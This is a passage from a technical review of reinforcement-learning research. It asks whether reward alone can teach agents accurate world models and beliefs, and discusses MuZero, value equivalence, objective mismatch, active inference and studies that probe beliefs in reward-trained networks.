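The environment is assumed to have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. It receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

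The proof extracts the world model by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. In a simplified version, the robot from the four-square example, whose moves succeed nine times in ten, is allowed to see which square it is on. It has to attempt a move 100 times, and it chooses in advance between two goals, more than k successes or at most k. A competent robot will choose "more than 80" if k is 80, and "at most 97" if k is 97. It will switch when k is near 90, which shows, without anyone inspecting its network, that it treats the probability of success as about 0.9.

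An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, because the two targets are almost equally good near the switching point. Longer goals reduce this error because the spread in the number of successes grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, so it shrinks as a fraction of the total.

The theorem's error bound has the same form. If P is the true probability of a transition and n is the depth of the goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most roughly proportional to √(P(1 − P)/n). When the failure rate δ is small and n is large, the bound scales as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that fails often must therefore contain an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on deep enough goals.

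The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. An event of probability 0.01 is fifty times rarer than one of probability 0.5, but the maximum error is only about five times smaller, so the error as a fraction of the probability can be ten times as large. An agent could do well at most goals while knowing little about rare transitions, which may include the most dangerous ones.

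Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not extend to short-sighted agents. A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy reveals nothing useful about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

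These results support design (a) only indirectly. They imply that if reward alone produced a broadly competent agent, that agent would contain a world model without a separate learner. But an agent trained on one fixed reward may never face the variety of goals that the theorem requires. And because the theorem applies to any training method, it cannot show that reward is a good training signal. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit world models, because if general agents have to learn a model anyway, designers gain little by trying to avoid one.

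Full observability is a more serious restriction for the lion problem. The recovered model describes what happens after an action in a known state, so it corresponds to T in the belief update. It does not include a belief about which state the agent is in. Richens and colleagues leave open what a similarly flexible agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

### Bayesian behaviour without a Bayesian design

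An older experiment did involve hidden variables. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on many related tasks. Some were bandit tasks, in which an agent tries to maximise its total reward by repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The payoffs change from task to task, so the network has to work them out from the results so far.

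In theory, training of this kind should produce Bayesian behaviour. Suppose the designer draws each option's chance of paying out uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and one option has paid out on three of four tries. Averaged over all the tasks in which this could happen, its chance of paying out next time is 4/6, or about 0.67, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. A policy that relied on a different number would sometimes choose the wrong option and lose reward. The range of training tasks therefore serves as a prior, although nobody writes one into the network.

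Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks behaved very much like exact Bayesian agents. Their internal computations were also similar, since one system could approximately simulate the other. These findings are the closest support for Fox's claim, because the networks in the bandit tasks received no separate training signal for their beliefs. However, the tasks were small enough for researchers to calculate the exact Bayesian solution, and the networks trained extensively on tasks of the same kind. Direct measurements are needed to determine whether larger reward-trained networks hold accurate beliefs.

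### Evolution and a single lifetime

Byrnes took the title of *Reward Is Not Enough* from the DeepMind hypothesis, which he thought conflated two kinds of learning. If reward means reproductive success, the hypothesis is trivial, because evolution did produce perception and language. He considered it mostly false if reward means a signal that trains a brain during its lifetime, because brains also learn in other ways, including by prediction.

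The same ambiguity affects artificial agents. Reward could be the standard an outer process uses to select whole designs, or the signal that trains an agent's weights as it acts. Humans already show that an outer process can be enough. But such a process might well select an agent of design (c) if protected beliefs helped the agent earn more reward. The hypothesis would then be true even though reward never trained the agent's beliefs directly.

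Byrnes anticipated the reply that an agent with several learners is still a reinforcement-learning agent, only a more sophisticated one. He did not dispute this, but he did not think it was the paper's claim. The McGill slides also present evolution as an alternative to the hypothesis, on the grounds that artificial agents may face a much broader range of goals than reproduction.

Alexander made a similar distinction in his exchange with another commenter. Animals can see because sight helps them find food and avoid predators, but explaining how they see takes a textbook on the eye. Similarly, the usefulness of accurate beliefs explains why an agent would have them, but not how it learns them.

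### Where two of the authors stand now

Sutton himself gives reward a limited role in how an agent acquires knowledge. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he described four components of an agent: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the agent's current situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. He said the model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by acting and observing what happens, using everything it senses. The model must also predict reward, which he called a small but crucial part of the model.

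Sutton told Communications of the ACM that such a model is what people mean by knowledge. Together, his remarks imply that an agent acquires most of its knowledge by prediction, even if it needs that knowledge only to gain reward. This view is closer to designs (b) and (c) than to (a), but it does not settle how to train the perception component, which would have to recognise a lion.

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that reward maximisation alone is not enough when the agent's current state does not contain everything relevant to the future. The agent then has to construct a useful state for itself, for example by writing an address in a notebook or tidying a workspace. Such actions earn no reward at the time, and standard algorithms obscure their later benefit by treating the effects of the missing information as noise. An agent may eventually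 learn these habits through luck and averaging, but Harutyunyan and colleagues do not expect it to learn them reliably. They note that designers of deep reinforcement-learning systems routinely add other training objectives to shape what their networks represent.

Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that an agent's behaviour may, and should, maximise reward, but they claim that a different principle, coherence, has to produce that behaviour. Coherence means a good fit between the agent and its environment. They propose to represent it with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle, or phase. An agent usually estimates value by multiplying features, which describe the situation, by weights, which express what the agent values. If a feature and a weight both have size 1 and their phases differ by 60 degrees, the real part of their product is 0.5 and the imaginary part is about 0.87. They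 interpret the imaginary part as confusion. Aligning the phases removes it and raises the real part to 1, so the agent gains value by making sense of its situation.

The proposal has no finished algorithm and no supporting experiments. It is also not an epistemic learner in the sense of designs (c) and (d), because aligning a weight with a feature does not test a forecast against an outcome. Its criticism of reward is easier to assess. That criticism concerns how reliably an agent learns, while Fox's argument was about which beliefs earn the most reward once learned, so both could be right.

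## The case for training beliefs on what matters for action

Supporters of a middle position between separate learners and a single reward signal want the task to influence what the agent learns to predict. They agree that reward alone teaches an agent too little about the world, but they object that a predictor trained without regard to the agent's purposes wastes training on things that don't affect any decision.

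### The cloud and the missile

In a hypothetical video game, a cloud of 3,000 pixels drifts across the screen while a missile of 4 pixels flies towards the player's ship. A world model is trained to predict the next frame, but it is so small that it can track only one moving object. Its loss is the number of pixels it gets wrong, which includes every pixel of an object it does not track. The loss is 3,000 if it tracks the missile and 4 if it tracks the cloud, so training on prediction produces a model that tracks the cloud. Only the missile affects the reward, and a policy that relies on this model cannot dodge the missile.

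The model ignores the missile because the missile is small, not because it is unpleasant, so this is not wishful thinking. A larger model could track both objects. But under a strict version of design (c), reward cannot make a small model track the missile instead, however many ships the agent loses.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem the name "objective mismatch", meaning the gap between what makes a world model accurate and what makes it useful for choosing actions. They studied an agent whose neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner uses the network to simulate many action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

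One study compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run. Accuracy was the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions. On transitions from expert play, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. This relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend on data representing the full range. This suggests that accuracy matters mainly in the situations a good policy encounters.

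In another experiment, they took a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the planner perform worse without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for planning. It doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces such a model, because they searched for a harmful change. But *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictive accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

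### How a planner exploits errors

A model with a small average error can still have a large error on the plan that a planner chooses. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, all worth 0. The model values 990 of them correctly and overrates the other ten by 20 points. The average error is only 0.2 points, but the planner will choose one of the ten overrated plans and get 20 points less than predicted. Underrated plans do not make up for this, because the planner never chooses them.

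The result resembles wishful thinking because the agent acts on a belief that is too optimistic, but reward never trained that belief. The model made ordinary errors, and the planner chose the plan that those errors made look best. Blocking the reward gradient, as in design (c), does not prevent this. Experience can correct the model when a plan turns out worse than predicted, but only for plans the agent has tried.

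Errors are most likely where the model has little data. As Lambert and colleagues explain, engineers traditionally collect data across a machine's whole range before using a model of it for any task. A reinforcement-learning agent collects data while pursuing its goal, so most of the data come from the states it usually visits. Lambert and colleagues trained their cartpole models while the agent kept the cart near the centre. The models still worked when the target moved slightly, but performance fell as the target moved into areas with less data.

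One advantage of separate beliefs is that agents with different goals can share them, but this advantage is limited. A hiker and a photographer can share a belief module only if its training covered what both of them need to know.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the best route to the goal. This improved cartpole performance with small datasets but made the results more variable with larger ones. Training on examples too close to the best route also produced worse models, because the planner's random variation took the cart into states the model had not learned. A more basic limitation is that the designer must know the best route in advance.

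They considered weighting each example by its reward, which would not require that knowledge, but they expected this weighting to concentrate the model on states near the goal and neglect the states that lead there.

### When two models count as the same

A more radical response is to change the definition of a good model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planning algorithms repeat, called the Bellman update. For a policy π, a state s and a function v that assigns a value to every state, the update is:

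T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[r + γv(s')]

A Bellman update gives the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. For example, a model of a video game that leaves out a cloud is equivalent to the true one as long as the cloud affects neither the reward nor any of the value functions.

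An equivalent model can also be wrong about things that do matter. Suppose a path leads with equal probability to a picnic spot worth 10 points or a lion worth 0. With no immediate reward and γ at 1, the update gives 5. A false model in which the path always leads to a dull field worth 5 also gives 5. This model leaves out the lion and the uncertainty, but it is value equivalent for a hiker with these values. For a photographer who values the lion at 20 and the other two places as before, the true model gives 15 and the false one still gives 5.

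Adding policies and value functions to the sets rules out more false models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets are broad enough, only the true model remains, provided that it was among the candidates. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, five policies (one for each action) and 20 value functions (none a weighted sum of the others) are enough. Richens and colleagues have a similar result, that a wide range of goals forces an agent to contain an accurate world model.

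A designer can save capacity by using narrower sets. Grimm and colleagues also prove that training for the highest likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one, as happened with the cloud. They trained limited-capacity models of both kinds on the same data from random play. In a navigation task with four rooms and a simple catching game, planning with the value-equivalent models earned more reward in every comparison, and the advantage was especially large when capacity was most limited.

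### How MuZero learns its model

The best-known example of this approach is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of each board game to look ahead. MuZero learns a model for this purpose, consisting of three functions:

- The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a collection of numbers.
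- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the probability of choosing each action.

MuZero chooses a move by using these functions to search a tree of possible futures. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The search produces new move probabilities and a new value estimate, which are usually better than the network's own.

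To train, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the starting position and runs the model forward five steps, using the actions MuZero took. At each step, it compares the predicted reward, policy and value with their targets. The reward target is the reward received, and the policy target is the set of move probabilities from the search. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next several steps and the search's estimate of what follows. Training adjusts the model's three functions together to reduce the total error.

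MuZero's loss does not measure whether the hidden state matches the real state of the game or contains enough information to redraw the screen. Everything MuZero predicts is either reward or its own choice of actions, so it is a form of design (a). But although reward determines what the model has to predict, the right answer comes from the outcome of the game, so the model does not benefit from optimistic errors. If it predicts a win and MuZero loses, the error goes up. The protection against such errors is weaker in Atari, because the value target includes an estimate from the search, which can be wrong.

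MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, even though it had to learn how the game works. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, against 1,921 per cent for the best earlier system, which did not plan with a model. Training the model to predict observations as well may add little on such tasks. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), doing so made MuZero's model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change its behaviour.

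These successes provide little evidence about beliefs under partial observability. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### What a tailored model loses

A model tailored to one policy may fail when the policy changes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on cartpole, 30 on a spacecraft-landing game and 20 on Atari Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the total reward of different action sequences and compared the predictions with the rewards those sequences would have produced in the real game.

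MuZero's models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors grew over horizons of up to ten steps (five in Breakout), even for the policy that had collected the training data. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for their own agents. The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In cartpole and the landing game, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious weakness because a model that can't evaluate better policies accurately is of little help in finding them.

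He and colleagues next tested how much the models contributed to planning. They replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, and in some runs they also removed the policy's suggestions about which actions to explore. Without those suggestions, planning worked to some degree in cartpole but failed completely in the landing game and Breakout. With them, planning did better than the policy alone in cartpole and the landing game, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

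In the cartpole experiments, the policy's suggestions kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. This limits how much the search can exploit the model's errors, but also makes the agent less likely to discover a plan very different from what it already does.

These experiments changed the policy but not the reward. As the case of the photographer shows, changing the reward could be worse, because the training does not require the model to preserve a distinction that made no difference to the old reward, such as the one between the certainty of a dull field and an even chance of a lion. He and colleagues suggest that training a model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

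One compromise is to predict everything but use reward to sort the predictions. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's belief under partial observability into a belief about the state and a belief about noise. The state belief has to predict the reward and how the state responds to actions. The noise belief covers the rest, and together the two have to account for the observations. In the video game, the missile would belong to the state and the cloud to the noise.

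Cao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks with noisy images. Their model still uses capacity to represent the cloud, but the policy doesn't have to use that part.

### Attending to importance without corrupting beliefs

Demski recognised this problem in his own proposal. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he wrote that a predictor should focus on important things and limit the processing power it uses. But these are practical concerns, and he feared that letting them influence the predictor could corrupt it, as parasitic rules had corrupted Holland's classifier systems.

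He was also dissatisfied with the division on theoretical grounds. The complete class theorem gives an agent a practical reason to have beliefs. But in Demski's two-part agent, the beliefs have to come first because the agent needs them to work out which choices are good, so it cannot justify them by their practical results without relying on those same beliefs.

A proper scoring rule can account for importance if the designer places the weights carefully. Suppose again that 30 per cent of yellowish blobs are lions, and that the designer multiplies the Brier score by 7 for every forecast about a blob. The average score becomes seven times as large, but the best forecast is still 0.3. A small network will devote more of its capacity to blobs, perhaps at the expense of clouds, but it will have no incentive to exaggerate the chance of a lion.

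If the designer multiplies the score by 7 only when the blob turns out to be a lion, the average becomes 2.1(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0.75. The forecaster would then learn to report a 75% chance of a lion when the true chance is 30%. A weight doesn't harm calibration if it depends only on what the forecaster knows beforehand, but a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast. Demski's worry still applies to an agent that learns its own weights from reward, because it might learn weights that depend on the outcome.

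### When the right update depends on the goal

A commenter on Demski's post argued that for some agents, beliefs and goals cannot be separated even in theory. These agents use incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of how the world works. Such a hypothesis is consistent with many possible environments and assigns them no probabilities, so the agent judges a plan by its result in the worst of them. In the commenter's full mathematical version, environments can fit a hypothesis to different degrees, and those that fit poorly count for less.

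For example, suppose a coin toss will send a hiker down a north path or a south path. A guidebook says that exactly one of the paths has a lion, but not which one or how likely each is. On the north path, the hiker can walk on, which loses 20 points if the lion is there, or take a detour, which always loses 3. On the south path there is nothing to decide. Before the toss, the average losses are:

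| Loss from a lion on the south path | Plan for the north path | Average loss if the lion is north | Average loss if the lion is south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Walk on | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | Detour | 1.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 0 | Walk on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | Detour | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If a hiker would lose 100 points to a lion on the south path, the best plan is to walk on after being sent north, because the worst case is a lion in the south, and then the north path is safe. If the hiker would lose nothing to a lion in the south, the best plan is to take the detour. Two hikers with the same guidebook, both on the north path, should therefore treat the danger in front of them differently depending on what they would have lost to a lion on the south path.

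In ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent's utility function does not affect the updated belief, because the update discards whatever would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. In the commenter's rule, the agent assumes the worst environment for those unrealised events, then checks which continuations of its actual situation would fit the hypothesis. The utility function determines which environment is worst, so it affects the updated belief.

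This argument does not justify training beliefs on reward. The utility function affects beliefs through a fixed formula, and its effect comes from planning for the worst, not from a preference for pleasant beliefs. The argument also depends on the worst-case rule, since a hiker willing to assign a probability to each path could use Bayes' rule and leave the stakes out of the update.

### One objective for perception and action

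Active inference is an attempt to derive both perception and action from a single objective based on prediction. It comes from the free-energy principle, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. For perception, the objective is to minimise the variational free energy:

F = −E[ln p(o|x)] + KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x)]

Here o is the observation, x is the hidden state, p(x) is the belief before the observation and Q(x) is the belief after it. The expectation E averages over Q. The first term is small when the new belief explains the observation well. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so it is small when the belief changes little. Bayes' rule gives the belief that minimises the total.

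For action, the agent chooses a plan π with a low expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π))]

The first part, the goal term, uses p̃(o), a probability distribution that is high for observations the agent prefers. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) explains that the logarithm of p̃ can serve as reward. The second part, the information term, measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its belief about the hidden state. Because of the minus sign, more informative plans score better.

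The walker sees a yellowish blob with a 30 per cent chance of being a lion. Suppose p̃ is 0.1 for seeing a lion, 0.45 for grass and 0.45 for still seeing a blob. If the walker does not look, the goal term is 0.80 and the information term is 0. If the walker looks and always learns the truth, the goal term rises to 1.25 because the walker may see a lion. Subtracting the expected information gain of 0.61 gives a total of 0.64, which is lower than 0.80, so the walker looks.

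Supporters say the information term has the advantage of following from the theory, whereas many reinforcement-learning researchers add exploration bonuses by hand. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that the term follows from the theory. They extended the variational free energy to future observations while keeping its mathematical form. The resulting quantity penalises information gain, because the original formula favours beliefs that stay close to the prior.

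Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is present "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future. In the example, their version adds 0.61 back to the total for looking, which raises it to 1.25, so the walker would not look.

Defenders instead derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that persist over time. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already presented it as an upper limit on how surprising a future state would be for a system that settles into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues acknowledged a derivation of this kind, but replied that a different starting quantity then needs to be justified. They also limited their analysis to discrete time steps and allowed that a justification might exist in continuous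 time.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes later work that dropped the steady-state assumption and derived the same quantity from a system's most likely paths. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), the most likely paths of certain systems look as if they maximise expected information gain while minimising expected cost. This provides a principled reason for the information term in systems that satisfy the assumptions. It does not show that an artificial agent trained only to predict well will seek information, so a designer who wants that behaviour still has to include an objective that produces it.

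Active inference also uses different objectives for planning and perception. Millidge and colleagues point out that the expected free energy used for planning does not become the variational free energy used for perception once the observation is known. Expressing preferences as predictions can also distort beliefs. If the walker's only model were biased towards pleasant observations, it might conclude that the blob was grass because it preferred grass.

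Millidge and colleagues propose an objective that measures the difference between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. The objective keeps the information term and matches the variational free energy when the observation is known. It uses an unbiased model to predict what will happen and a biased copy to represent what the agent wants. The agent acts on the world to try to make the two agree, and its preferences do not alter the unbiased model. So although perception and action share one objective, the proposal keeps a division much like the one in design (c).

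## Whether reward alone teaches accurate beliefs

On Fox's view, the memory of a network that learns only from reward should come to hold something close to a Bayesian belief. Supporters of a separate epistemic learner expect the network to learn too little or too slowly from reward. Supporters of the middle position expect it to learn about whatever affects its reward and to ignore the rest. Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot show which position is right, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state.

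Some researchers have trained networks on reward and then looked for beliefs inside them. Others have changed the training signal and compared the resulting agents' performance.

### Beliefs inside reward-trained networks

Mikulik and colleagues had found nearly Bayesian computations in networks trained on bandit tasks. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for similar computations in navigation tasks. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the total future reward expected from each action. Temporal-difference errors were the only training signal, so this is design (a). Because they knew the rules of each environment, they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief at every step and compare it with the network's memory.

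In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. It then has to walk along a corridor of length 50 and turn toward the treasure. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the treasure is up or down. The maze has 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so a memory that always identified the right one would carry log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits.

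Mutual information rose during training as the agents earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. This maze tests memory more than judgement, because an agent that remembers everything is always certain where it is. The correlations were lower, between 0.53 and 0.60, in a longer maze, a maze where 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction, and two mountain walks where the agent had only a noisy altitude reading.

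Such a correlation could arise even if the beliefs did not improve. An agent that never leaves the start of the corridor meets few different situations, so even an accurate memory would carry little information. Lambrechts and colleagues partly ruled this out by testing the networks on histories from other policies, including one that moved completely at random. Mutual information measured on these histories also rose during training, although it was lower when the behaviour was more random.

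The researchers also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the network's memory carried more information about the maze and less about these variables. The change continued long after the agent had found the best policy. As the middle position would predict, reward taught the network to track the equivalent of the missile in the earlier video game and forget the equivalent of the cloud.

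*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that take no actions and only predict reward, as a critic does. The main task copies an experiment with mice. A drop of liquid arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, except on 10 per cent of trials, when no drop comes. Suppose half the drops arrive within two seconds. If none has come by then, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 90 per cent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent. In the paper's version of the task, an exact belief consists of 25 probabilities, but the network has to output only one number, the expected future reward.

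A linear formula applied to the activity of a 50-unit network accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the 25 probabilities before training and 67 per cent after. Learning to predict reward therefore improved the network's representation of the hidden state, but not all of the 67 per cent can be credited to training.

### What a decoder can detect

A decoder is a formula that estimates beliefs from a network's activity. Researchers fit it to the correct beliefs, so some of its success comes from the fitting. Even an untrained network holds traces of its recent inputs, and a decoder can combine these into a fair estimate of the belief. Hennig and colleagues found that some networks could predict reward nearly as well as fully trained ones even when training adjusted only the weights that turn the network's activity into a prediction.

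A network also doesn't need a decodable belief to predict reward well. Trained networks with only two units matched the predictions of a model that used exact beliefs, but a decoder could recover much less of the belief from them. The activity of the two units was enough to work out the expected reward, much as a value-equivalent model can leave out parts of the environment and still give the right value.

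Hennig and colleagues therefore added a test that does not depend on a decoder. They gave each network an odour, then no further input, and measured how long its activity took to return to its resting state. They repeated this with a reward. An exact belief settles about 2 seconds after a reward but takes longer after an odour, because a reward may still arrive up to 2.8 seconds after the odour. Every trained network showed this pattern, and the untrained networks did not.

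In a second task, the drops were either small or large for five trials at a time, and the network had to infer the current size from recent rewards. Its activity between trials settled into a different pattern for each size. The two patterns stayed distinct through pauses as long as those in the training data but merged during longer ones. The network had learned to remember the size only for as long as its training required, whereas an exact belief about the size would not fade with time.

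Neither a decoder nor mutual information can detect a belief that is consistently wrong. If a network's internal estimate of danger were always half the true probability, a decoder fitted to the true probabilities would double it, and the mutual information would be the same as for an accurate estimate. These experiments are therefore good evidence that reward can teach a network to keep the information an accurate belief requires, but much weaker evidence that the network weights that information correctly when it chooses an action.

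### When reward is too scarce to teach

In *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019), Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues called the reward signal "generally too weak" to teach a network everything a belief should contain. They relied on a 2018 study by Moreno and colleagues for this claim instead of testing it themselves. That study compared networks that learned only from reward with networks that learned from the true hidden states.

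Their own experiments use imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's demonstrations and receives no reward from the environment. They trained a belief module jointly with the policy, using the imitation signal and several prediction losses. On simulated movement tasks, the resulting agent performed substantially better than one whose belief module learned separately from the task. The result favours design (b) over design (c), though the agents learned from imitation rather than reward.

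Gangwani and colleagues also identified a way the imitation signal could destroy beliefs. The signal trains the agent to become indistinguishable from the expert. If the two were compared only on their beliefs, the module could succeed by producing the same belief regardless of the agent's history. To prevent this, the researchers included actions in the comparison and added the prediction losses.

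*Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Daley and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence about scarce reward. Its agent uses design (b). A recurrent network learns to act from reward and must also reconstruct the correct belief, which a simulator calculates during training. The reconstruction loss is cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability. After training, the agent needs only its own observations.

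In Hallway-2, a maze with very unreliable sensors and movements, an agent trained on reward alone scored 0.10. Adding belief reconstruction raised the score to 0.35, which matched a planning program that knew the rules of the maze. In the larger of two tasks where a rover looks for valuable rocks, it raised the score from 6.2 to 14.7, while the planner scored 19.2. In an easier maze, the score rose only from 0.50 to 0.54.

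Nguyen and colleagues also tried a privileged critic, which estimates future reward during training using information that the policy never sees. A critic that saw the true state raised the score in Hallway-2 to 0.26 but made little difference in the rover tasks. Better estimates of future reward therefore did not reliably substitute for training the policy's own memory.

The gap was wider in three robot tasks that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In one, a robot finger had to find the top plate in a stack by touch and grasp it, without knowing the stack's height. Only the agent with belief reconstruction reached a perfect success rate in all three tasks. Its policies also succeeded every time on a physical robot, without further training.

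Suppose an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In the other 999 it gets no reward, and once the critic has learned to expect none, its temporal-difference errors are close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing from reward. The belief loss still corrects the network after every touch, so the robot already has a useful memory when it first succeeds.

A less expected result was that an agent given the exact belief as its input did significantly worse in the robot tasks than the agent that had to reconstruct the belief, although it did about as well in the mazes and the rover tasks. It had nothing left to infer about the hidden state, but it still had to learn from a rare reward how to interpret a long list of probabilities and act on it. When Nguyen and colleagues made this agent reconstruct the belief as well, it made up roughly half of the difference.

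### Tuning and separately trained vision

These comparisons depend on how good the reward-only agents were. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) reports that in earlier studies, recurrent agents tended to do worse than methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information. Ni and colleagues chose the network architecture and training settings more carefully and repeated the comparison in 21 environments taken from work on six of those specialised methods. Their recurrent agent learned faster and reached a higher final score in 18 of them.

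This is the best evidence here for design (a), because a plain memory trained without a belief objective was usually enough. It is also a reason for caution about Nguyen and colleagues' results, since some of the advantage of belief reconstruction might disappear against a better-tuned baseline. But tuning does not remove the problem of rare rewards. Nor does a high score prove that an agent's beliefs are accurate. For example, the hikers followed the same rule and earned the same reward, although one had a prior of 5 per cent and the other 50 per cent.

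Other work suggests that an agent can learn to process images without reward. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image encoder to match pairs of observations that an agent had made a short time apart. Only the policy learned from reward. In most of the environments tested, which included Atari games and simulated robots, this agent did at least as well as one trained entirely on reward.

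That supports Byrnes's view that Ned's visual system doesn't need to learn from the signal that trains his decisions. But the encoder only learned to process what the agent could see. An agent also needs memory to form beliefs about what it can't see, and a method that works for vision may not be enough for that.

### Learning to read a belief

When two complete agents differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference matters. Gupta and colleagues therefore changed only the encoder, which compresses the agent's belief into a short list of numbers that the policy acts on. Within each task, they kept the source of the belief, the policy network and the reinforcement-learning algorithm the same. A program outside the agent supplies the belief as a set of guesses about the hidden state, usually 100 of them, called particles. Each particle is weighted by its share of the probability.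 In some tasks, a particle filter, a standard tool in robotics, updates the particles after each observation. In others, the program calculates the belief exactly or draws the particles from a known distribution.

The encoder does not have to work out the belief. It only has to learn which features of the belief to pass on, which should be easier than what the recurrent networks had to do. It learned this in one of three ways:

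- **Reward:** the encoder starts from random weights and learns together with the policy.
- **Reconstruction:** a second network has to rebuild the particles from the encoder's output. The loss measures how far probability would have to move to turn the rebuilt belief into the original.
- **Task label:** a second network has to use the encoder's output to predict something relevant to the task, such as the position of a target.

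After reconstruction or label training, the researchers discarded the second network and trained the policy on reward, either with the encoder frozen or with small further changes to it. They used eight tasks. One, in which a car has to find out which end of a track holds the reward, has only three possible beliefs, so there was nothing to pretrain on. Three of the encoders solved it every time from reward alone. The other seven were:

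- **Ant Tag:** a four-legged robot has to find and tag a moving target that it can see only from nearby. In Lantern Ant Tag, it can see only half as far.
- **Hideout Ant Tag:** the target is in one of two dens, and entering either of two other dens ends the attempt in failure.
- **Odd–Even:** the agent has to name a hidden whole number from 1 to 50. Each clue is a number near the hidden one, and is odd or even to match it.
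- **Beacon Sweep:** the agent has to reach five survivors who are sending radio signals.
- **Faint Beacon and Diffuse Beacon:** the agent may reach only one of the five. In Faint Beacon it must choose the survivor who transmits least often, and in Diffuse Beacon the one whose signals are most scattered.

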